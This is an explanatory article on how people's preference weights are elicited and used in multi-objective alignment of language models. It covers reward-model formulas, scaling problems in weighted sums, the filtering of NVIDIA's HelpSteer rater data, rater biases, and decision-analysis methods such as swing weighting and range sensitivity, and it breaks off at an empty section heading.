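# Asking people how to weigh attributes when aligning AI models: elicitation, reliability and disagreement between raters

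## What a preference vector is and who supplies it

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model on several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, whereas ordinary training uses one overall score. These qualities often conflict. For example, a full answer to a question about fireworks is more useful than a refusal but also riskier. Anyone who trains a model this way has to decide how much each quality counts, usually by giving each one a weight. Researchers call the list of weights a preference vector and the qualities attributes.

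The weights are supposed to represent what people want. Decision analysts and psychologists were asking people for such weights decades before language models existed, but in recent AI work researchers have often chosen the weights themselves.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The process starts with comparisons. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater, meaning a person who judges responses, picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that raters tend to prefer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set out the assumption that links choices to numbers, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between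 their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

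Giving each response a single score is convenient but loses information. Suppose 100 raters compare a thorough answer about mixing cleaning products with a cautious one, and 50 pick each. The two answers get the same fitted reward, though perhaps none of the raters thought them equally good. The score also hides the reasons behind it, since a helpful but reckless answer and a safe but useless one may both get a middling score. A developer who later wants a more cautious model has no separate weight for caution to adjust and must collect new comparisons.

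By 2023 a common remedy was to collect a separate judgement for each attribute. BeaverTails, a dataset that Zhou and colleagues used, has two preferences for each pair of answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and these can favour different answers. Developers fit a separate reward model to each set of preferences, so every answer gets one score per attribute.

### What a weight means

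Training still needs a single number to maximize. Scalarization turns several attribute scores into one, most simply with a weighted sum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the reward for a response is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A's total is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.9 − 0.4w, so A scores higher when w exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. Lowering w from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore changes the preferred response from A to B.

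If harmlessness is scored out of 10 instead, A gets 4 and B gets 9. With everything else the same, including the weight of 0.6, the totals become 2.14 for A and 3.90 for B, so the choice switches from A to B even though nobody has changed their mind.

| Weight on helpfulness | Harmlessness scored out of | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | A |
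| 0.6 | 10 | 2.14 | 3.90 | B |
| 0.9375 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.03 | A |

The last row gives the weights that restore the original trade-off. That trade-off depends on the ratio of the two weights, which works as an exchange rate. At 0.6 to 0.4, one point of helpfulness is worth 1.5 points of harmlessness. If harmlessness points shrink to a tenth of their old size, one point of helpfulness must be worth 15 of them, which means weights of 0.9375 and 0.0625. So "helpfulness matters 60%" means nothing until somebody defines a point of each attribute.

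This is a practical problem because reward models do not score responses in matching units. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores depends on how lopsided the raters' choices were. If 90% of raters call one response the less harmful, the fitted gap is about 2.2. If 60% call one response the more helpful, it is about 0.4. If the two attributes then get equal weights, a typical harmlessness gap counts more than five times as much as a typical helpfulness gap, though no one chose that ratio.

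Other scoring models use other units. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two serious answers to one prompt scored 3.08 and 2.84 on helpfulness. Two joking answers to the same prompt scored about 1.0 each on humour, and −2.17 and −1.24 on harmlessness. It is not obvious what weighting these three scales "a third each" would mean.

Some methods rescale the scores first. Lee and colleagues discuss an earlier method, MO-ODPO, which uses the weighted sum only to decide which of two sampled responses wins. They note that unless the rewards share a scale, the one that varies most determines the winner, so MO-ODPO uses each reward's known bounds to rescale it to roughly 0 to 1. The weights then have a definite meaning, but it depends on the bounds. If the range for harmlessness widens to include a much worse response, ordinary differences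 in harmlessness shrink, and so does their influence at any given weight. Lee and colleagues' own system trains the language model on the raw weighted sum, so its percentages apply to whatever units the scoring models use.

The meaning of a weight also depends on the rule that combines the scores. Suppose a third response, C, scores 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness. C is a reasonable compromise because it is more harmless than A and more helpful than B, yet no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. At the tie point of 5/9, A and B both score 0.678 and C scores 0.656. At every other weight, C trails the leader by more.

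*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains part of its system with Tchebycheff scalarization, a rule that can reach such compromises. The rule judges a response by its worst weighted shortfall from a target level. With equal weights and a target of 1 for both attributes, it picks C, whose worst shortfall is 0.4, against 0.5 for B and 0.6 for A. A weighted sum with the same weights picks B. So a rater who says "both matter equally" has not settled which response should win, because that also depends on the rule.

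### Models that take the weights as input

The direct way to use preference vectors is to train a separate model for each one. For one pair of attributes, Lee and colleagues found that eleven vectors took eleven training runs and about 102 GPU hours. Another family of methods uses less compute by training one model per attribute, then averaging the models' parameters or next-word predictions with the vector as the weights.

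A third approach trains a single model that takes the vector as an input. Lee and colleagues write the vector into the prompt in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short description of each attribute and an instruction to prioritize those with higher weights. At each training step, the program draws a vector, adds it to the prompt, collects a response and rewards the response with the sum of its attribute scores, weighted by that vector. One run took just under 9 GPU hours, and the finished model accepts any vector.

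In their sample answers to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks, elk and bear when all the weight is on helpfulness. With the weight split evenly, it gives a shorter list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

The percentages in these prompts affect the model's responses mostly because of training. When Lee and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base model, without this training, its responses barely changed, while the trained model's responses covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of attributes it had not trained on. The base model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and a current model might well respond more to the prompt alone. Even then, its "80%" might not match the rate at which anybody would trade one attribute for the other.

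Chen and colleagues leave the language model frozen and apply the weights while it writes. At each word, every attribute can push the model towards the words that score well on it, and the attribute's weight caps how hard it can push. A solver then works out how the competing pushes balance. Li and colleagues keep a small stock of components built for particular vectors, and for a new vector they combine the components nearest to it. (In work on task arithmetic, which edits models by adding and subtracting their parameters, "preference vector" can also mean a difference between the parameters of two models; Li and colleagues build their components from such differences, but they call those "objective vectors", and here a preference vector is always a list of weights.)

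All these methods take the vector as an outside input. Chen and colleagues write that the user specifies it, and Lee and colleagues write that users can ask for any trade-off by changing the prompt. Other methods predict a weight for each prompt or fit one to each person.

### Where the numbers come from

Researchers need preference vectors to test whether a model follows the weights it is given. Li and colleagues use 11 vectors for two attributes, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 13 for three. They say the vectors are meant "to simulate various human preferences", but they don't ask people to choose them. Lee and colleagues also use 11 and 13 vectors. Zhou and colleagues had already said in 2023 that they varied the weights to represent diverse preferences instead of tuning them to specific groups.

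Chen and colleagues use the largest grid of the four, with 31 vectors over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Three vectors put all the weight on one attribute, to check that the method can handle the simplest request a user might make. Fifteen trade off two attributes with the third at zero, which gives enough points to draw a curve for each pair. The remaining 13 mix all three, with an emphasis on the region near equal weights, where Chen and colleagues expect simple blending of reward models to be most fragile.

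These are good reasons for testing a piece of engineering, but they are not evidence about people, and the grid looks odd as a set of real people's preferences. Among the 13 mixed vectors, humour has an average weight of 0.40, against roughly 0.30 each for the other two attributes. Six of the 13 put humour clearly first, while two put helpfulness first. Li and colleagues' test with five attributes includes a stranger case. One of its three vectors gives a third of the weight to complexity and another third to verbosity, which it is hard to imagine anyone wanting.

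The choice of vectors matters because neither method is better for all of them. Chen and colleagues compare their method with GenARM, an earlier one that adds up the influence of separate reward models. They score each response by the weighted sum of its rewards under the vector it was given, then average over the grid. Their method wins overall, 0.723 to 0.684, and by much more when the trade-off is between helpfulness and humour. GenARM does better when helpfulness has no weight and the trade-off is between harmlessness and humour. Which method suits users better therefore depends on their preferences, and the average over the grid assumes that those preferences are spread the way the researchers spread the points.

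The choice of vectors also affects training. Lee and colleagues train more on the vectors the current model handles worst, which helps it cover the whole range, but they don't consider whether anyone holds those preferences. A developer who knew that nearly all users gave helpfulness a weight between 0.5 and 0.7 might reasonably concentrate training on that range.

Testing a model on a grid of weights can show that it responds to them, but deploying it means choosing a particular vector. In the example above, the choice between 0.5 and 0.6, a single step on the usual two-attribute grid, determines whether the user gets response A or response B. If people are to supply the vector, three questions need answers. The first is whether to ask them for the weights themselves, for scores on each attribute, or only for choices between responses, from which someone else infers the weights. The second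 is how far to trust their answers, since a small slip can change the outcome and a rater may not know what scale a weight refers to. The third is what to do when raters disagree, since a model can take only one vector at a time.

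## Scoring responses one attribute at a time

Weights multiply attribute scores, so a preference vector is useless until someone has scored responses on each attribute. HelpSteer, a series of datasets from NVIDIA, is probably the fullest public record of how to collect such scores. NVIDIA published its instructions to raters and changed them between releases, so readers can see how many decisions go into a single score.

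### Choosing and defining the attributes

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier datasets for recording which response raters preferred but not why. A model could therefore learn to favour long responses because the preferred ones tended to be long. Open Assistant, a dataset built by volunteers, did score quality, creativity and humour separately. But humour barely correlated with quality (−0.10), and models trained on the data still got facts wrong, rambled or oversimplified.

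The NVIDIA team chose five attributes, each rated on a five-point scale from 0 to 4: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It chose correctness and coherence partly because of research on summaries and long answers. Its reasons for the other two are odder, because they concern what sways raters rather than what makes a response good. The team included complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because longer responses had tended to win comparisons.

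Higher scores for complexity and verbosity also aren't always better. A verbosity score of 4 means the response is long for what the prompt asked, and the best response may well score 2. A weighted sum can't favor a middle score, because a positive weight always rewards more verbosity and a negative weight always rewards less.

A regression on the four narrower attributes explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness scores. The rest could come from qualities those attributes don't cover, or from noise, since only one rater scored each response.

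Attribute definitions also involve value judgements. The rater instructions for HelpSteer2, the 2024 successor to HelpSteer, include an example prompt that asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness and coherence. The developers had therefore decided, before any rater gave a view, that the shorter answer deserved an extra point for helpfulness.

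### HelpSteer2, from prompt to score

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five attributes and rebuilt the collection around agreement between raters, having found in early trials that noisy scores hurt training. The procedure went like this:

1. The team took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and obtained two responses to each prompt from different sources, mostly its own models.
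2. At least three raters scored each response on all five attributes. They came from a pool of about 1,000 people in the US, hired through the data company Scale AI, and each scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other.
3. If the raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored the response.
4. The team kept the three raters who agreed most and dropped the others.
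5. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice, and Scale AI removed the work of raters whom it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with the rest.
6. The team deleted prompts where the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2, which removed about 10% of the samples.

The team eventually discarded about half of the ratings it had collected, leaving 10,681 prompts with two scored responses each. The table shows agreement between raters at three stages, measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

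| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After the final filter | Rise from the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

Some raters probably got better at the job. Between the first two columns, the team clarified awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But in the same period it also dropped outlying scores and removed raters who disagreed with the others. Wang and colleagues do not separate these effects, so better rating may not explain all of the change.

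The last column is easier to interpret because the final filter only removes data. For helpfulness, it accounts for 0.085 of the total 0.326 rise in kappa, so selection explains at least a quarter of the rise. The team filtered on helpfulness alone, and kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. One would expect this pattern if the filter removed disagreements about helpfulness and nobody's judgement improved.

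Suppose three raters score a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two more raters score it 1 and 4. The selection described earlier keeps the three closest scores, 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.67. The response then looks uncontroversial, although two of the five raters thought it was bad. The average of all five scores is 2.4.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a companion dataset, gives better evidence on the size of the effect. It published the raters' direct choices between the two responses, collected alongside the scores. Agreement on the raw choices was 0.489. Keeping the three closest choices and deleting prompts where those were still more than 2 apart raised it to 0.843, and deleting prompts whose average choice was about zero raised it to 0.878. The raters received no new guidance between these measurements. The comparison is loose because the answer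 scale was different, but selection alone can evidently produce a larger rise in agreement than the one seen for helpfulness scores. It seems likely that selection caused most of that rise too. Agreement on coherence is more likely to have really improved, since the question about earlier turns must have confused people and the final filter added only 0.041.

Filtering is a sensible way to get clean training data, but the agreement figure of 0.791 covers only the ratings kept after filtering. A new rater would probably agree less closely with the others. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the differences between raters come from personal preference.

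### Who chose the weights

Having collected five scores, the team still needed one number for training. For its first set of training pairs it ignored four of them: the response with the higher helpfulness score won, and the team discarded ties. For later training it used a "goodness" score:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

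Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the values that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, not by asking raters. RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one response marked as better and one as worse. When the search included all five attributes, it gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity −0.4. The benchmark's labels therefore determined how much each attribute counted. Wang and colleagues noted in HelpSteer2-Preference that some labels in RewardBench's hard chat category came from GPT-4. This means a language model's preferences partly shaped weights that are supposed to represent people's.

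The weights are also weaker evidence about importance than they look. Correctness has a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.65, but the two scores have a correlation of 0.943 and almost the same spread, so the split between them hardly changes the total. Leaving coherence aside, moving the whole 0.8 from correctness to helpfulness would give a total that still has a correlation of about 0.98 with the old one. A search for weights on such scores can therefore return almost any split.

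HelpSteer2-Preference tested a reward model that predicts only helpfulness. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for a model that predicts all five attributes, with weights tuned on that benchmark by trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute. The difference is small, but the simpler model needs no weights, which also means users have none to adjust.

### Overlap and the halo effect

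Correctness and helpfulness are so close partly because their definitions overlap. Under the HelpSteer2 instructions, a response gets 0 for correctness if all its information is wrong, if it is completely irrelevant, or if it attempts the wrong task. It gets 0 for helpfulness if it misses what the user wanted, so a careful rater has to give an irrelevant response 0 on both. The correctness scale also includes completeness, which most people would regard as part of being helpful.

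The correlation between correctness and helpfulness is also partly causal, since wrong answers are usually unhelpful. It was 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose in HelpSteer2 because newer models nearly always write coherently, so how helpful a response is depends mainly on its factual accuracy. The rise may also be partly due to a change in method. HelpSteer2 averages the scores of three raters where HelpSteer used one, and averaging cancels some of the random error that lowers correlations.

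Scores on different attributes may also correlate because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score on each attribute. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a 1977 definition by Nisbett and Wilson, under which the effect operates even when people have enough evidence to judge the attributes separately. For example, a rater who dislikes a response may mark it down for accuracy without checking any facts. A high correlation between two attributes could come from either the halo effect or real overlap. Telling them apart requires changing one quality while holding the other fixed, then seeing whether the second score moves.

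In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark whether each response had each of ten kinds of error, while a separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. Some of the responses were decoys that the same model had written for a different prompt. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt makes it useless to the user but doesn't change whether its claims are true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters rightly marked the decoys as irrelevant and did not mark them down for repetition or refusal. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the decoys than in the other responses. These raters never gave an overall score, so they can't have been matching their answers to one. Hosking and colleagues suspect that they formed an early opinion of the response and let it affect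 every later answer.

Their other experiment varied the tone of the responses. Hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or very confidently, and raters again marked errors. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response sounded confident. Crowd workers found more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

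The researchers admit that their own marking is an imperfect standard, and the study used 2023-generation models. Current models make fewer and subtler mistakes, which could well make raters rely on tone even more, though the study didn't test this. If the bias persists, a developer who gives more weight to correctness will also give more weight to sounding sure.

Hosking and colleagues think precise instructions, several examples and trained, knowledgeable raters would reduce the problem but not remove it. HelpSteer2 had all of these to some degree, and its raters could tick a confidence box when they were unable to verify a key fact.

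### Scoring one response or comparing two

The original HelpSteer raters scored each response on its own. Wang and colleagues chose this to limit cost, because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses. Four responses need four ratings or six comparisons, and ten need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better.

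The HelpSteer2 raters therefore scored the two responses on every attribute and then chose among seven options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and including one for cases where neither response was valid. The team left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. The choices mostly followed the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the gap in helpfulness. But where the two helpfulness scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, which scores alone would not have captured.

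Comparing two responses has its own problems. The HelpSteer2 raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second responses, or the last thing read may leave a stronger impression. How raters use the scale also seems to depend on who trains them. In HelpSteer3, the 2025 release, raters hired through Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while raters hired through the translation company Translated tended to choose slight preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, suggest that the two vendors may have trained people differently, though the prompts also differed in difficulty.

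In MultiPref, another public dataset, raters compared responses on each attribute. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by four people from a pool of 227. Two had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowd workers. Each rater picked the better response overall, and separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They could say that a response was clearly or only slightly better, or declare a tie, which they did in about 26% of the overall judgements that *ResponseRank* used.

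Raters using this form don't have to decide what a 3 means. It gives differences between responses, which are all a weighted sum needs to choose between two of them. But it doesn't record how good either response is, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones can produce identical answers.

Scoring attributes one at a time raises the problem of units again. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which reuses MultiPref, codes each attribute preference as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1. Suppose a rater finds response A clearly more helpful (1) and response B slightly more harmless (−0.5). With only these two attributes, A wins if helpfulness has a weight above one third. If "slightly" counted as 0.25 instead, A would win with any weight above one fifth. The rater has not said whether "slightly" is worth half of "clearly", or whether a clear gain in harmlessness is as large as a clear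 gain in helpfulness.

### The whole before the parts, or after

The HelpSteer2 instructions listed helpfulness first among the attributes and described it as an overall quality rating. The HelpSteer3 instructions put it last, as a rating that "accounts for all other axes above" along with anything they miss. A rater who decides the overall score first may adjust the attribute scores to fit it. When the overall score comes last, raters have at least considered each attribute, but the HelpSteer3 instructions make the overall score a summary of the attribute scores, so it can hardly differ much from them.

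The instructions given to raters also influence their final choice between responses. HelpSteer3 raters had to keep this choice consistent with their overall scores, using "slightly better" for a gap of 0 to 1 points and "much better" for a gap of 2 or more. Agreement on these choices was 0.890 after the usual filtering, but it partly reflects this shared rule. The HelpSteer2-Preference instructions also set an order of priority, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and told raters to resolve trade-offs in favour of the higher-ranked attribute. Weights estimated from these choices will therefore partly reflect the priorities that NVIDIA wrote down.

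Survey researchers have known for decades that earlier questions affect the answers to later ones, and recent tests find the same with language models acting as raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that scoring all the criteria in one questionnaire gave significantly different results on many of them from scoring each separately. It recommends asking separately if the scores are supposed to be independent. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffled the order of the criteria in a scoring prompt, using six criteria for stories and four for summaries, and found that a criterion's score could depend on its place in the list, even when the judges had already been corrected for a bias towards particular positions on the answer scale.

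Human raters may respond differently, and these results don't show how large the effect is for them. Hosking and colleagues report a priming effect among their crowd workers: what they saw earlier influenced their later answers. A project like HelpSteer could test this with little extra work by giving each rater the attribute questions in a random order.

### Reasons, ticked or written

HelpSteer2 raters gave scores and also ticked boxes for particular faults. The boxes under correctness included wrong information, irrelevant information and failure to address a false premise in the prompt. In HelpSteer3, the boxes for irrelevant information and false premises are under coherence. Those faults now lower the coherence score instead, so a weight of 0.8 on correctness would mean something different in the two datasets.

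Raters also wrote down why they preferred a response. In HelpSteer2-Preference they wrote freely, about four sentences on average. HelpSteer3 limited them to one or two sentences. The table gives the percentage of justifications that mention each attribute, estimated either by counting keywords such as "accurate" or "concise" or by having a language model classify the text.

| Attribute | HelpSteer2-Preference, model classifier | HelpSteer2-Preference, keywords, 2024 count | HelpSteer2-Preference, keywords, 2025 count | HelpSteer3-Preference, keywords |
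|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5 | 11.0 | 39.2 | 16.5 |
| Correctness | 61.4 | 12.9 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
| Coherence | 30.3 | 3.5 | 66.5 | 49.5 |
| Verbosity | 23.6 | 4.0 | 46.5 | 31.2 |
| Complexity | 8.0 | 0.6 | 17.1 | 9.2 |

The two middle columns differ by a factor of five for correctness, even though they come from the same dataset and the same published list of keywords. The 2025 count looks more believable for correctness because it is near the classifier's figure, but for coherence it is more than twice the classifier's. Complexity comes last in every column, while the order of the other attributes depends on who is counting and how.

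Even a reliable count of how often raters mention each attribute would be a poor substitute for weights. Raters mention what distinguishes the two responses in front of them, so an attribute on which both do well will rarely come up, however much people care about it. Instructions also affect the count. Length came up more often for coding prompts (38.0%) than for general ones (31.3%), which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra instructions for HelpSteer3's coding raters, who had to check that the code had enough comments.

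Written reasons also cover only the influences that raters notice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9% of justifications, and an authoritative tone in 0.3%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that their raters concentrated on substance. That may be right, but the crowd workers who missed errors in confident responses would be unlikely to give the confident tone as their reason.

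## Asking raters directly how much each attribute matters

Scores and written reasons do not add up to a preference vector. NVIDIA took its weights from a benchmark, and the obvious alternative is to ask people. Stated weights are the weights a rater reports in answer to a question about how important the attributes are. (Revealed weights, by contrast, come from the rater's choices between actual responses.)

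Since the 1970s, decision analysts have asked people directly how much each attribute matters, to help them choose between jobs, medicines and sites for power plants. They found that people's weights depend heavily on the elicitation format, meaning the exact question and answer scale.

### Sliders, points, ranks and picks

The simplest format is direct rating. The rater marks each attribute on a scale, often a slider from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each mark by the total so that the weights sum to one. This only works if a mark of 80 means twice as much weight as a mark of 40, and a mark of 0 means no weight. The rater also never has to choose between attributes, and can give them all the highest mark.

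Dividing 100 points among the attributes forces raters to make trade-offs, because a point given to brevity can't go to another attribute. It also requires arithmetic, which gets harder as the list grows. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) had 14 criteria for deciding which medical treatments a health system should pay for. They thought 14 was too many to rank or divide points among, so they first grouped the criteria under headings.

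Ranking avoids numbers, at least for the rater, who only puts the attributes in order. The analyst then converts the order into weights, often with the rank-order centroid formula. For n attributes, the one in position i gets

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

With three ranked attributes, the top one gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61, the next gets (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28 and the last gets (1/3)/3 = 0.11. These are the averages of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, and are a sensible guess if the analyst knows only the ranking. But the formula sets the gaps between the weights, so if two raters both rank helpfulness first, it gets 0.61 for each of them, even if one thinks it matters barely more than harmlessness and the other thinks harmlessness is trivial.

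In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a few attributes at a time and picks the most important and the least important. Van Til and colleagues showed raters 12 sets of four criteria, with each criterion appearing equally often. The analyst calculates the weights from how often raters pick each attribute as most or least important. Raters can't rate every attribute as highly important, but they have to make many picks and never say how much more important one attribute is than another.

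### Pairwise ratios

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, in which the rater compares two attributes at a time and says which matters more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Each answer is a ratio of the two attributes' weights. Comparing every pair produces more answers than the analyst needs to calculate the weights, and the answers are usually inconsistent with one another.

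Suppose a rater says that correctness is 3 times as important as clarity, clarity is 2 times as important as brevity, and correctness is 5 times as important as brevity. The first two answers imply that the last ratio should be 6. The usual remedy is to arrange the ratios in a square matrix and take its principal eigenvector, which spreads the inconsistency over all three answers and here gives weights of 0.65 for correctness, 0.23 for clarity and 0.12 for brevity. The extra answers let the analyst measure how far a rater contradicts herself, which a slider can't do. But the number of pairs grows from 3 for three attributes to 21 for seven and 91 for fourteen.

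### Swing weighting and trade-off questions

In swing weighting, the question includes each attribute's worst and best levels, because a weight means little without them. The analyst describes a response that is at its worst on every attribute and asks which attribute the rater would move to its best level first. That improvement gets 100 points. The rater then picks the next most valuable improvement, scores it below 100, and repeats this for the remaining attributes.

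Suppose the worst response is harmful and 600 words long, and the best is harmless and 150 words long. The rater would change harmful to harmless first, so that change gets 100 points, and the rater gives 40 points to cutting the length. The weights are then 100/140 = 0.71 for harmlessness and 40/140 = 0.29 for brevity.

Now suppose the model improves, and its responses range only from 200 to 150 words. Saving 50 words is worth much less to the rater than saving 450, so she gives it 5 points. (If she valued each saved word equally, it would get 4.4 points, so 5 is about right.) The weights become 100/105 = 0.95 and 5/105 = 0.05, although she likes short answers as much as before. A slider labelled "How important is brevity?" would give her no reason to move it, because the question doesn't specify whether the longest response is 600 words or 200.

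Trade-off questions get at the same weights without asking for any. The rater compares two hypothetical responses, one harmless and 600 words long, the other 150 words long but less safe. She adjusts how safe the short one is until the two seem equally good. If she stops at 0.6 on a scale where 0 is harmful and 1 is harmless, the balance is

$$w_{\text{harm}} \times 1 + w_{\text{brev}} \times 0 = w_{\text{harm}} \times 0.6 + w_{\text{brev}} \times 1$$

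so the weight on brevity is 0.4 times the weight on harmlessness, and the weights are again 0.71 and 0.29. This comes closest to what a weight does in training. It is also the hardest question to answer, since the rater has to picture a response that is "0.6 harmless", and the analyst has to know the value of every level between worst and best. A variant called pricing out uses money as the common unit and asks what each improvement is worth in cash.

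| Format | What the rater gives | Answers needed for seven attributes | Does the question state a range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | A mark for each attribute | 7 | No |
| Dividing 100 points | A share for each attribute | 7 | No |
| Ranking | An order | 1 ordering | Only if the analyst adds one |
| Best-worst scaling | The most and least important in each set of four | 14, from seven sets | No |
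| Pairwise ratios | A ratio for every pair | 21 | Only if the analyst adds one |
| Swing weighting | An order of improvements, then points | 1 ordering and 6 numbers | Yes |
| Trade-off questions | The level that makes two responses equally good | 6, or 21 with cross-checks | Yes |

### Do people adjust for the range?

In theory, when an attribute's range narrows, its weight should shrink in proportion. Experimenters test this by asking people for weights, changing the range and asking again. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) did this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, using both direct statements of how many times more important one attribute is than another and a regression that infers weights from people's overall judgements. People adjusted their weights too little under both methods, and the shortfall was larger for the direct statements.

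They measured the shortfall with a range sensitivity index, which is 0 when people don't change their weights and 1 when they change them as much as the theory requires. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The index uses odds, which are an attribute's weight divided by the weight on everything else. In the example above, the odds for brevity should fall from 0.4 to 0.05. A rater with an index of 0.34 would lower them only to 0.28, so the weight on brevity would drop from 0.29 to 0.22 instead of 0.05.

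An error of that size can change which response wins. Suppose a 200-word response scores 1 on harmlessness and 0 on brevity, and a 150-word response scores 0.8 on harmlessness and 1 on brevity. With weights of 0.78 on harmlessness and 0.22 on brevity, the shorter response wins by 0.84 to 0.78, so saving 50 words outweighs a fifth of the distance between harmful and harmless. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the longer response wins by 0.95 to 0.81.

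The format makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-offs in two experiments. According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Swing weights and trade-offs therefore help a good deal but don't solve the problem. Trade-offs also put more weight on the top attribute than swing weights did.

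In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, however, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) found no difference between people who were shown the attribute ranges while making pairwise comparisons and people who were not. They could not tell why. Participants had already worked with the ranges in other parts of the experiment, so they may have had the ranges in mind throughout or ignored them throughout.

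One explanation for this insensitivity to range is that people answer a different question from the one the analyst has in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people imagine a plausible range of their own and see no reason to change their weights when the available options change. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, of which five found no sensitivity to range. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that people couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they used the range they were shown.

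This matters for AI because attributes differ in how familiar they are. Most people know what a long answer looks like, so they probably already have a range for length in mind, but they have no everyday sense of what a harmlessness score of −2.17 from a reward model means. I would guess that raters adjust better for unfamiliar scores than for length, but nobody seems to have tested this on language models.

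### Fixing the range once

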